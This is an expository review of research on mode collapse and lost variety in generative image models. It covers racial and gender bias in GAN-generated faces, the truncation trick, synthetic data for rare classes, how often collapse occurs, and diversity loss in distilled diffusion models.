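Jain and colleagues found a smaller loss of women for DCGAN in a larger test, which used a commercial face classifier to label 5,000 training images and 5,000 images from each GAN. Women made up 16.5% of the training images, 14.8% of ProGAN's images and 11.8% of DCGAN's. DCGAN's share was 28% lower than the training data's, compared with two thirds lower in the smaller test. (The printed p-value for ProGAN is 0.09, but the percentages imply about 0.01.) The share was only 3.9% for AdaGAN, a method designed to reduce mode collapse, but its images were so poor that the classifier couldn't assign a gender to 11.8% of them.

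Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for limited data, on three sets of 12,000 images from FairFace, a dataset with race labels. Black faces made up 20%, 50% or 80% of each set, and the rest were white. Raters then labelled 1,000 images from each generator by perceived race. In all three cases, the share of Black faces in the training data fell within the 95% confidence interval for the generated images. The same was true for FFHQ, a popular collection of 70,000 face photographs, where only 4% of a labelled sample were Black.

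With samples of this size, a 20% share has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so Maluleke and colleagues could have missed a small decline, but not one as large as DCGAN's.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in almost every respect. An earlier pilot, Jain, Manikonda and colleagues (2018), in *Imagining an Engineer*, helps to separate some of the differences:

| | 2018 pilot | Jain and colleagues, 2020 | Maluleke and colleagues, FairFace |
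|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | DCGAN | DCGAN and ProGAN | StyleGAN2-ADA |
| Training images | 13,634 | 17,245 | 12,000 |
| Passes through the data | 925 | 50 | About 2,080 |
| Image size | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
| Images shown to raters | About 60 real, 60 generated | 50 real, 150 from each GAN | 1,000 from each generator |

Short training is unlikely to be the main reason DCGAN lost minority faces, because the losses in the pilot were large even after 925 passes. Feminine faces fell from 16.67% to 5.08% and non-white faces from 30.91% to 13.56%. The samples were tiny, but one-tailed tests on the implied counts give p-values of about 0.02 and 0.01. Short training may still have made ProGAN look worse than it would have with more time, since StyleGAN2-ADA processed about 29 times as many images as the GANs in the 2020 study.

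Architecture is a better-supported explanation. DCGAN and ProGAN trained on the same photographs for the same number of passes, and ProGAN produced 17 non-white faces in 150, compared with DCGAN's 2. The loss and training procedure also differed, so this comparison doesn't identify which part of the design mattered. StyleGAN2-ADA is newer than both, and its training included the R1 penalty, which DCGAN's did not.

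Neither study varied image size on its own, but small, blurry images make the labels less reliable. When Jain and colleagues required more raters to agree before counting a DCGAN face as feminine or non-white, the shares of both groups fell further. They took this as evidence that the minority faces were of lower quality, but some of the missing faces may also be ones that raters found hard to classify. In the pilot, raters agreed well about gender (a kappa of 0.765, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about skin colour (0.326).

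Sample size affects how large the losses appear. The 20% baseline for feminine faces comes from 10 of 50 photographs, so the true share could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. But the 5,000-image test also showed a loss, so small samples can't explain all of DCGAN's decline.

More recent work on faces suggests that both GAN design and labelling matter. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained BigGAN and several diffusion models on CelebA, which has labels for 40 attributes. They used the same classifier to label real images and 10,000 generated ones, then measured how far each attribute's share shifted between the two. For the largest diffusion model, the average shift was as low as 0.71 percentage points for attributes with a clear divide, such as wearing glasses, and 3.25 points for attributes that vary by degree, such as looking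 young. BigGAN's shifts were considerably larger, although its images scored about as well overall.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that mode collapse may be responsible. However, a small diffusion model shifted about as much as BigGAN, so the problem isn't unique to GANs. The measure also doesn't capture the direction of the shift, so a larger average shift doesn't show that BigGAN produced fewer people from minority groups.

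The difference between the two kinds of attribute helps interpret the older results. If a classifier's scores follow a bell curve with the dividing line through the middle, shifting the generated scores by a tenth of a standard deviation changes the attribute's share by four percentage points. If the scores form two separate clusters with the line in the gap, the same shift barely changes the share. Skin colour varies by degree, so a GAN that made all its faces slightly paler could move many of them across the line without dropping any group. A fall from 24% to 1.33% would need a large shift, but a small one might explain the weaker result for ProGAN.

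Some evidence also suggests a problem in the discriminator. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, ran all of FFHQ through the discriminator of a trained StyleGAN3. Darker faces and darker images scored lower, and raters labelled none of the 100 highest-scoring faces as Black. Frequency in the training data doesn't fully explain the pattern, because some of the highest-scoring colours, including pink hair, are rare there.

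Such a discriminator could push a generator toward lighter faces. But Grissom and colleagues didn't measure what the generator produced, and low scores alone are hard to interpret. An ideal discriminator gives low scores where the generator produces too many samples, so low scores for darker faces could in theory mean that the generator was producing too many of them. In addition, the generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's score, not its value. StyleGAN3's discriminator has the same design as StyleGAN2's, and Maluleke and colleagues found that StyleGAN2-ADA preserved the racial mix.

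A GAN can also preserve a group's share of the images but generate that group less well. When Maluleke and colleagues ranked images by perceived quality, the best faces of each race came disproportionately from generators trained mostly on that race. After adjusting for how many white faces each generator produced, they found that 71% of the ten best white faces came from the generator trained on the mostly white dataset and none from the one trained on the mostly Black dataset. The difference almost disappeared among the top 500. Raters also preferred white faces to Black ones in 55.2% of comparisons between real photographs, so comparisons of quality across races partly reflect the raters or the original photographs.

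### Truncation gives up variety on purpose

Maluleke and colleagues found that the "truncation trick" could cause a generator to lose the racial mix it had preserved from its training data. Many developers and public demonstrations use this trick during sampling to make images look better.

StyleGAN first converts the random noise into an intermediate vector $w$, and then turns $w$ into an image. Truncation moves $w$ toward the average vector $\bar w$:

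$$w'=\bar w+t\,(w-\bar w)$$

At $t=1$, the vectors are unchanged. At $t=0.5$, every vector is half as far from the average, and at $t=0$ the generator produces only the average face. Images near the average tend to look better because the generator was trained most on that region. In Maluleke and colleagues' tests, raters preferred images made at $t=0.5$ to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons.

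Truncation also removed minority faces. Without it, about 4% of the faces from the FFHQ generator were Black, and with truncation set to 0.5, none were.

A simple model shows why the loss is so steep. Suppose one direction in the space of $w$ follows a bell curve around the average, and the generator produces a minority face whenever $w$ lies beyond some point in that direction. For a 4% group, that point is 1.75 standard deviations out. Halving all the distances means that only vectors that began 3.5 standard deviations out still reach it:

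| Minority share at $t=1$ | Share at $t=0.75$ | Share at $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 13% | 4.6% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

A thousand images at $t=0.5$ would then probably contain no faces from a 4% group. Race doesn't actually depend on a single direction, but the model fits the main finding that truncation favours whichever group is already in the majority. When Maluleke and colleagues truncated the generator trained on mostly Black faces, the share of Black faces rose. They labelled these larger samples of 10,000 images at each of eleven truncation levels with an automatic classifier that was right about 84% of the time.

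Truncation can look like mode collapse in a set of samples, but the generator can still produce the missing faces, and its user can recover them by setting the truncation level $t$ back to 1. An audit of a GAN's diversity therefore has to state $t$.

### Objects missing from generated scenes

The face studies count groups that researchers chose in advance. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for missing content more broadly. They ran 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 real ones through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. They then compared the average area that each kind covered in the two sets.

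ProGAN's images of churches had too few pixels of people, cars and fences, and its bedrooms had too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. To compare GANs, Bau and colleagues computed a distance with the same formula as FID, but based on the area each type of object covers instead of image features. On bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for ProGAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two random samples of real bedrooms. StyleGAN therefore came fairly close to the real statistics, though it still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

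A low count could mean that the GAN draws people so badly that the segmentation network fails to recognise them. To check, Bau and colleagues took real photographs and searched for the closest image that ProGAN's later layers could produce. The whole generator can't produce anything that those layers can't. The search reproduced ProGAN's own images almost perfectly, so a failure on a real photograph was probably not caused by the search. When a photograph contained a large human figure, the reconstruction usually showed a plausible scene with nobody in it, rather than a distorted person.

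This omission would be hard to detect for a discriminator that judges images one at a time, so the generator may do better by leaving out something difficult than by generating it badly.

Rarity alone doesn't explain which objects the GAN left out. Bau and colleagues point out that people appear more often than fountains in the church photographs, yet the GAN under-represented people. Human figures vary greatly in pose and clothing, so the difficulty of generating them seems a likely factor, but the study didn't test this.

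### Synthetic data for rare classes

Developers who want more examples of a rare class can train a generator on that class alone, or give the generator the class label as input. The generator then can't omit the class, but its samples may still be unrealistic or nearly identical.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, tested this with photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. They cut three breeds to 20 training images each and five to 50, and left about 155 for each of the others. They then added 500 synthetic images for each of the eight rare breeds and trained a classifier on the result. Some of the synthetic images came from FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets. Others came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that they adapted to each breed with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added weights. They also tried classical transforms,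 such as flips and rotations of the real photographs. These are averages over three random seeds:

| Images added for rare breeds | Accuracy on rare breeds | Gap between common and rare breeds | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 12.8 points | – |
| Classical transforms | 79.1% | 14.8 points | 94 |
| FastGAN | 77.8% | 15.4 points | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion with LoRA | 82.7% | 11.1 points | 96 |
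| Half FastGAN, half Stable Diffusion | 80.7% | 12.9 points | – |

FastGAN made the classifier less fair, with a statistically significant increase in the gap ($p=0.013$). Stable Diffusion made it fairer, but the change was not statistically significant ($p=0.354$). In one run, accuracy on Birman cats, which had 20 training images, fell from 47.5% to 30.0% with FastGAN.

Gupta and Brown attribute the harm to mode collapse. In a two-dimensional plot of image features, FastGAN's samples for the breeds with 20 images formed two or three tight clusters away from the real photographs. The pattern was weaker for breeds with 50 images. Gupta and Brown suggest that GAN augmentation becomes harmful somewhere between those two sizes, but they call this a hypothesis because they tried only two.

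The clusters suggest low variety, but the images were also unrealistic, and either fault could mislead a classifier. The study's measure of coverage can't distinguish low variety from poor realism. It averages the distance from each synthetic image to the nearest real one, so a generator that copied a single real photograph 500 times would get a perfect score. Classical transforms, which involve no generator that could collapse, widened the gap almost as much as FastGAN, though less consistently. Adding 500 images derived from 20 originals may therefore be risky in itself.

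Differences in pretraining also confound this comparison of GANs with diffusion models. Stable Diffusion had already learned from an enormous collection of images before it was trained on these breeds, while FastGAN had to learn what a cat looks like from 20 or 50 photographs. The result is still useful to a developer choosing between the two tools, but it is much weaker evidence of how a GAN would perform with the same pretraining.

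Tables of records offer a comparison without that advantage. Devic, Gierschendorf and Garson (2026), in *CTTVAE*, trained several generators on the same six datasets, trained a classifier on each generator's output, and tested it on real records. The scores below are F1 scores for the minority class, which are high only if the classifier finds most of the minority cases and raises few false alarms:

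| Source of the classifier's training data | Income, 3 to 1 | Machine failure, 28.5 to 1 | Card fraud, 106 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.728 | 0.790 | 0.893 |
| CTGAN (a GAN) | 0.677 | 0.327 | 0.428 |
| CTABGAN (a GAN) | 0.612 | 0.327 | 0.498 |
| TVAE (an autoencoder) | 0.609 | 0.189 | 0.838 |
| TabDiff (a diffusion model) | 0.679 | 0.628 | 0.869 |
| SMOTE (interpolation between real records) | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.891 |

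The ratios give the size of the majority class relative to the minority. At 3 to 1, CTGAN was as useful as the diffusion model. At the more extreme ratios, where the training sets had only about 270 failures and 380 frauds, both GANs did far worse than the diffusion model. Scores for the majority class hardly changed, so overall accuracy would not have shown the problem.

CTGAN did badly despite a built-in remedy for rare categories called training-by-sampling. Instead of drawing records at random, it repeatedly picks a category and then draws records that belong to it, so that rare categories come up regularly. Devic and colleagues use a milder version in their own model, an autoencoder. It draws class $c$ with probability

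$$\lambda P_{\text{data}}(c)+(1-\lambda)P_{\text{uniform}}(c)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, fraud would rise from about 0.9% of the records sampled in training to about 25%. On machine failures, this sampling raised the base autoencoder's F1 score from 0.560 to 0.667. It makes the rare class appear often in training, but it can't add variety that a few hundred records don't contain.

The poor scores also aren't evidence that the GANs neglected the minority class in particular. CTGAN fitted both classes badly. Averaged over the six datasets, the Wasserstein distance between its records and the real ones was 0.103 for the majority class and 0.128 for the minority. TabDiff's distances were much lower, but its distance for the minority class (0.069) was more than double that for the majority (0.030). CTGAN also made larger errors in the correlations between columns, averaging 11.5% against TabDiff's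 2.1%, and a classifier needs those correlations to recognise fraud.

In *TabSCM* (2026), diffusion-based generators, including the paper's own, also clearly outperformed other methods at rebalancing HELOC, a credit dataset in which one class had been made five or ten times as common as the other. They brought a classifier's error rates back to about what they were with balanced real data.

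## How often does mode collapse occur?

Goodfellow judged in 2016 that complete mode collapse was rare and partial collapse common. He based this on experience and gave no count. To measure the frequency, researchers would need to define collapse, set a threshold for how much variety has to be missing, and count how many of a known number of training runs meet it.

The measured frequency of mode collapse depends heavily on how many modes a generator must miss to count as collapsed. The GAN that covered 693 of the 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST has collapsed if missing any mode is enough, but not if it has to miss half of them. The frequency also depends on which runs are counted. A developer may try dozens of settings and publish only the best, so most runs could fail even if every published GAN works.

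### Tuned GANs trained 50 times

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google Brain came closest to counting how often mode collapse occurs. They compared seven kinds of GAN on four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA. For each GAN and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the one with the best FID. They then retrained the GAN with those settings 50 times from different random starting weights, for a total of 1,400 retrainings.

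An asterisk in Lucic and colleagues' results marks a GAN with some runs far worse than the rest, usually because of severe mode collapse or a training failure. The least-squares GAN has asterisks on MNIST and CelebA. On CIFAR-10 its FID had a standard deviation of 47.5, while no other GAN's exceeded 5.0 on any dataset, so some of those runs probably failed too. Lucic and colleagues describe the other GANs as relatively robust to their starting weights. Severe collapse therefore seems to have been uncommon in well-tuned GANs on small images, which is consistent with Goodfellow's judgement.

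The actual rate of mode collapse is still uncertain. The asterisks do not distinguish it from other failures, and even a GAN with no failures in 50 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The results also come from the best of 100 settings. Lucic and colleagues scored each run by its best FID at any point in training, so a GAN that collapsed late kept its earlier score. FID can also miss a partial loss of variety, the kind of collapse that Goodfellow called common, so the study provides little evidence about how often that occurs.

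In a follow-up on larger images, results depended heavily on the settings. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) estimated that a developer using the non-saturating loss with a gradient penalty would have to try at least six settings to get an FID below 100, which is still poor. With spectral normalisation, the estimate was two. Bad runs must have been common, though the FID does not show how many of them had lost variety.

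Their summary statistics also obscure occasional failures. They plotted only the best 5% of models, and for each fixed setting they trained five times and reported the median FID. If a setting collapses in 20% of runs, the median reflects this only when at least three of the five runs collapse, which happens about 6% of the time.

### BigGAN's late collapse

Whether a GAN collapses can also depend on when its developers stop training. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN, which they trained on ImageNet with much larger batches and networks than earlier GANs. The images improved greatly, but then training collapsed:

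| Setting | Training step at collapse |
|---|---|
| Batches of 256, 512 or 1,024 images | None by step 1,000,000 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 732,000 |
| Batches of 2,048, networks 50% wider | 295,000 |
| The same, with two changes to how the generator receives its inputs | 152,000 |

The last two rows are averages over eight random seeds. In the last row, the standard deviation was only 7,000 steps, so the seeds gave similar results. A developer who stopped at step 100,000 would report no collapses, even though every run would probably have collapsed by step 200,000.

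Brock and colleagues could prevent the collapse only by making the images worse. The R1 penalty at its usual strength kept training stable but cut the inception score by 45%, and the weakest penalty that still prevented collapse cut it by 20%. They preferred to let training collapse and use a copy of the model saved just before. The discriminator also memorised its training images, classifying over 98% of them correctly but doing no better than guessing on new ones. Training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps when they used 292 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million.

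This is a collapse of the whole training process, which Brock and colleagues distinguish from mode collapse. Stopping training before it collapses does not guarantee varied samples. BigGAN-deep has low recall on ImageNet, so it would be a success in a count of training collapses but might not be in a count based on recall.

### Seven generators on the same appliances

Partial collapse is easier to study when several generators learn from the same data and the data have patterns that researchers can list. Guo, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2025), in *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)*, did this with the electricity use of eleven appliances, including a refrigerator, a printer and a coffee maker. They grouped each appliance's real activity into six patterns and measured what share of the six each generator reached. These are averages over the eleven appliances:

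| Generator | Share of patterns reached |
|---|---|
| RLP-GAN | 0.03 |
| RNN-GAN, LSTM-GAN, TraceGAN, CNN-GAN and BehaviorGAN | 0.12 to 0.26 |
| WaveGAN | 0.51 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 0.61 |

The coffee maker is the clearest example. Its real activity was spread over all six patterns, with 6% to 33% in each. All seven existing GANs put at least 91% of their output into a single pattern, and five put all of it there.

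By this measure partial collapse is very common, but the measure also penalises unrealistic output, because a generator reaches a pattern only if it produces at least one sample very close to a real example of it. A generator that produced one realistic pattern for each appliance and nothing else would score 0.17. RLP-GAN scored 0.03, or about two of the 66 patterns, so for most appliances it produced nothing close to any real pattern.

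The comparison also favours the new method. It sorts most appliances' activity into clusters, trains a separate generator on each cluster and samples the clusters in their real proportions, which builds in much of the coverage. Guo and colleagues chose its configuration separately for each appliance. They averaged over two splits of the data but did not repeat the training with different seeds, so the study shows large differences between generators but does not measure how often any one of them collapses.

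### Ten million StyleGAN faces

A large enough sample of generated faces can reveal ones that come up too often, even without a list of patterns to check against. In *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) drew 10 million faces from a StyleGAN trained on photographs of celebrities. They used a face-recognition network to find the faces that closely resembled the most others. The top 24 all looked like the same person.

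In a smaller sample of one million faces, the 80 nearest neighbours of the most repeated face were almost identical to it, while the neighbours of a randomly chosen face were varied. This is good evidence of intra-mode collapse in a generator known for its variety, but it does not show that the collapse was extensive, since 80 faces in a million are 0.008% of the output.

To compare generators, Wu and colleagues gave each face $x$ a score between 0 and 1:

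$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{1-\log\bar s(x)}$$

Here $\bar s(x)$ is the average similarity between $x$ and randomly generated faces. The similarity of two faces is at most 1, and it is 0 if they are too far apart to be the same person. The most repeated face scored 0.62 and the random one 0.35.

Wu and colleagues tested the score by adding 1,000 copies of each of three faces to a dataset of 18,000 different people. The highest score for a StyleGAN trained on this dataset was 0.81, compared with 0.59 without the copies. FID hardly changed, at 15.93 with the copies and 15.36 without them, so the score can detect repetition that FID misses.

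The score cannot be read as a frequency, however. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.81 means an average similarity of 0.79, so at least 79% of the generated faces would have to be similar enough to count as the same person. Each copied face made up only about 5% of the training data, so the threshold for "the same person" must be far too loose. The scores are useful mainly for ranking generators.

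Wu and colleagues trained a StyleGAN ten times with different seeds and found a similar amount of repetition each time, with an average score of about 0.43. Repeated celebrities in the training data don't explain this, because a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, in which they found no repeated people, had almost the same highest score (0.64 against 0.67). Mode collapse occurred in every run if this amount of repetition counts, but in none if the term only covers generators stuck on a handful of faces.

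### What published studies leave out

*A Systematic Review on Synthetic Medical Images Generation* states that mode collapse still occurs in many GANs for medical images, but does not give a number. A count of papers that report collapse would be hard to interpret, because researchers can report collapse only if they measured variety.

Many medical studies instead ask experts to tell real images from synthetic ones. In *Visual Turing test is not sufficient*, a letter about synthetic lung scans, Yamamoto and Higaki (2023) objected that images can fool an expert without being diverse. This happened in *Generating Brain MRI with StyleGAN2-ADA* (Lai, Mascalchi and colleagues, 2025). Two experts with at least 30 years' experience classified real and generated brain scans with an accuracy of 43% to 55%, about the same as guessing, but measures of diversity were low whether the GAN had trained on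 1,000, 2,000 or 3,227 images.

Studies that do measure variety can get different results for the same generator. Lai and colleagues found that coverage depended noticeably on how many synthetic images they used. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one lands near a given real image. If one sample in 10,000 lands near a particular real image, 3,000 samples have about a 26% chance of covering it, and 50,000 have a more than 99% chance.

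Small tests can find only severe collapse. *Automated generation of ground truth images of greenhouse-grown plant shoots* compared 100 synthetic images of each of three plant species with 100 real ones in a two-dimensional plot, and found no sign of severe mode collapse. This is reasonable evidence that the generator was not repeating the same few plants, but with only 100 synthetic images per species, the loss of a rare growth form could easily go unnoticed.

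Some studies use a measure that does not detect collapse. *ClinicalGAN*, which generates medical histories for patients in clinical trials, reports that its model covers 72% and 77% of the real data in two datasets, while an older model, TimeGAN, covers 2% and "suffers severely from mode collapse". These figures are alpha-precision, the fraction of *synthetic* records that resemble typical real ones. A generator that only repeated one typical patient history would have a nearly perfect score. TimeGAN's 2% shows that its records were unrealistic, but it may or may not have collapsed as well.

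Comparisons like this one can make collapse look more common than it is, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the older ones they compare it with. Some reporting practices make it look rarer. Lucic and colleagues note that researchers often report only their best FID, which lets them pick a lucky seed. Guo and colleagues left fully collapsed runs out of the averages for the existing GANs, because a generator with constant output can get very good scores on two of their measures of realism. That was reasonable, but the averages then omit the worst cases of collapse.

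### Recall compared with diffusion models

Researchers often say that GANs produce less variety than diffusion models, but the size of the gap depends on the GAN. On ImageNet, BigGAN-deep has a recall of 0.28 and StyleGAN-XL 0.53, compared with 0.57 for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2. *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library and benchmark that can reproduce 30 GANs, found that StyleGAN2 tends to produce more diverse but lower-quality images than BigGAN.

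A gap of 0.04 is too small to support much of a conclusion, because changing a single setting can have a larger effect. Most image diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the requested class or prompt from images in general. Like truncation in GANs, it reduces variety to improve quality. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) trained a one-step image generator with and without guidance, using both an adversarial loss and a loss based on a diffusion model. Recall on ImageNet was 0.62 without guidance and 0.51 with moderate guidance. The paper calls the lower figure mode collapse. By that standard, StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 are both borderline cases.

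The recall of 0.62 is also higher than DiT-XL/2's, although figures from different papers may not be strictly comparable. Evidently, a generator trained with an adversarial loss can avoid low recall, at least when it also learns from a diffusion model.

### Adversarial losses in fast diffusion models

Such hybrids are now one of the main uses of GAN training. An ordinary diffusion model is slow because it needs many steps. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to do the work of this "teacher" in one or a few steps, often with a discriminator to keep the output sharp. For example, *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) uses the relativistic pairing loss to train a video model so that a discriminator cannot tell its output after $n$ steps from its output after $n+1$.

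Distilled models often lose variety. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured the loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ images satisfies a prompt. If $q(x)$ is the chance that a single image satisfies prompt $x$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-q(x))^k\big]$$

Suppose a teacher model produces a satisfactory image 30% of the time for every prompt, while its student does so 80% of the time for half of the prompts and never for the rest. With one image per prompt, the student satisfies 40% of prompts on average and the teacher 30%. With ten images per prompt, the teacher produces at least one satisfactory image for about 97% of prompts, but the student does so for only 50%, because extra images don't help with the prompts it never satisfies.

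Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, drawing 256 images per prompt. Three of the benchmarks use the best score among $k$ images instead of a pass rate. Every student was ahead with one image, but with more images the teacher overtook four of the five on every benchmark. It never overtook the fifth, LCM-SDXL. For one of the four that fell behind, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Wang and colleagues also compared 100 images for each of three prompts that both models always satisfied. The teacher's images were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart, on average, in CLIP's feature space.

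This is the clearest recent evidence that loss of variety is common in a widely used type of model. It is less clear that the adversarial loss is responsible. LCM-SDXL uses consistency distillation, which trains the student to follow the teacher's path from noise to image, without a discriminator. But Sana-Sprint, which combines consistency distillation with an adversarial loss, was among the students that fell behind.

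Wang and colleagues also trained student models from the same teacher using different losses. Variety fell with DMD2, which trains the student to match the teacher's distribution of images, but held up with MeanFlow, a method related to consistency distillation. DMD2 combines an adversarial loss with an estimate of the reverse KL divergence, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them reduced variety.

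*Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) gives some reason to suspect the reverse KL. It says the GAN loss in DMD2 was meant to reduce the mode collapse that the reverse KL causes. It considers this remedy incomplete, because the two losses only counteract each other, and proposes replacing the reverse KL with an adversarial loss. If this is right, the discriminator may have preserved some of the variety in DMD2's students.

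Using so few steps may reduce variety. *STRIDE* (2026) describes a loss of variety per prompt in adversarial, consistency and score-based distillation, though LCM-SDXL's results suggest that it is not inevitable. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work that traced part of the loss to the student's first step, which fixes the image's layout too early. Using the slower teacher for only that step restored some of the variety. The paper's own method, ReSeed, also changes only the first step. It works without changing the student's weights, so the student must still be able to produce some of the images that seemed lost, as a truncated StyleGAN can.
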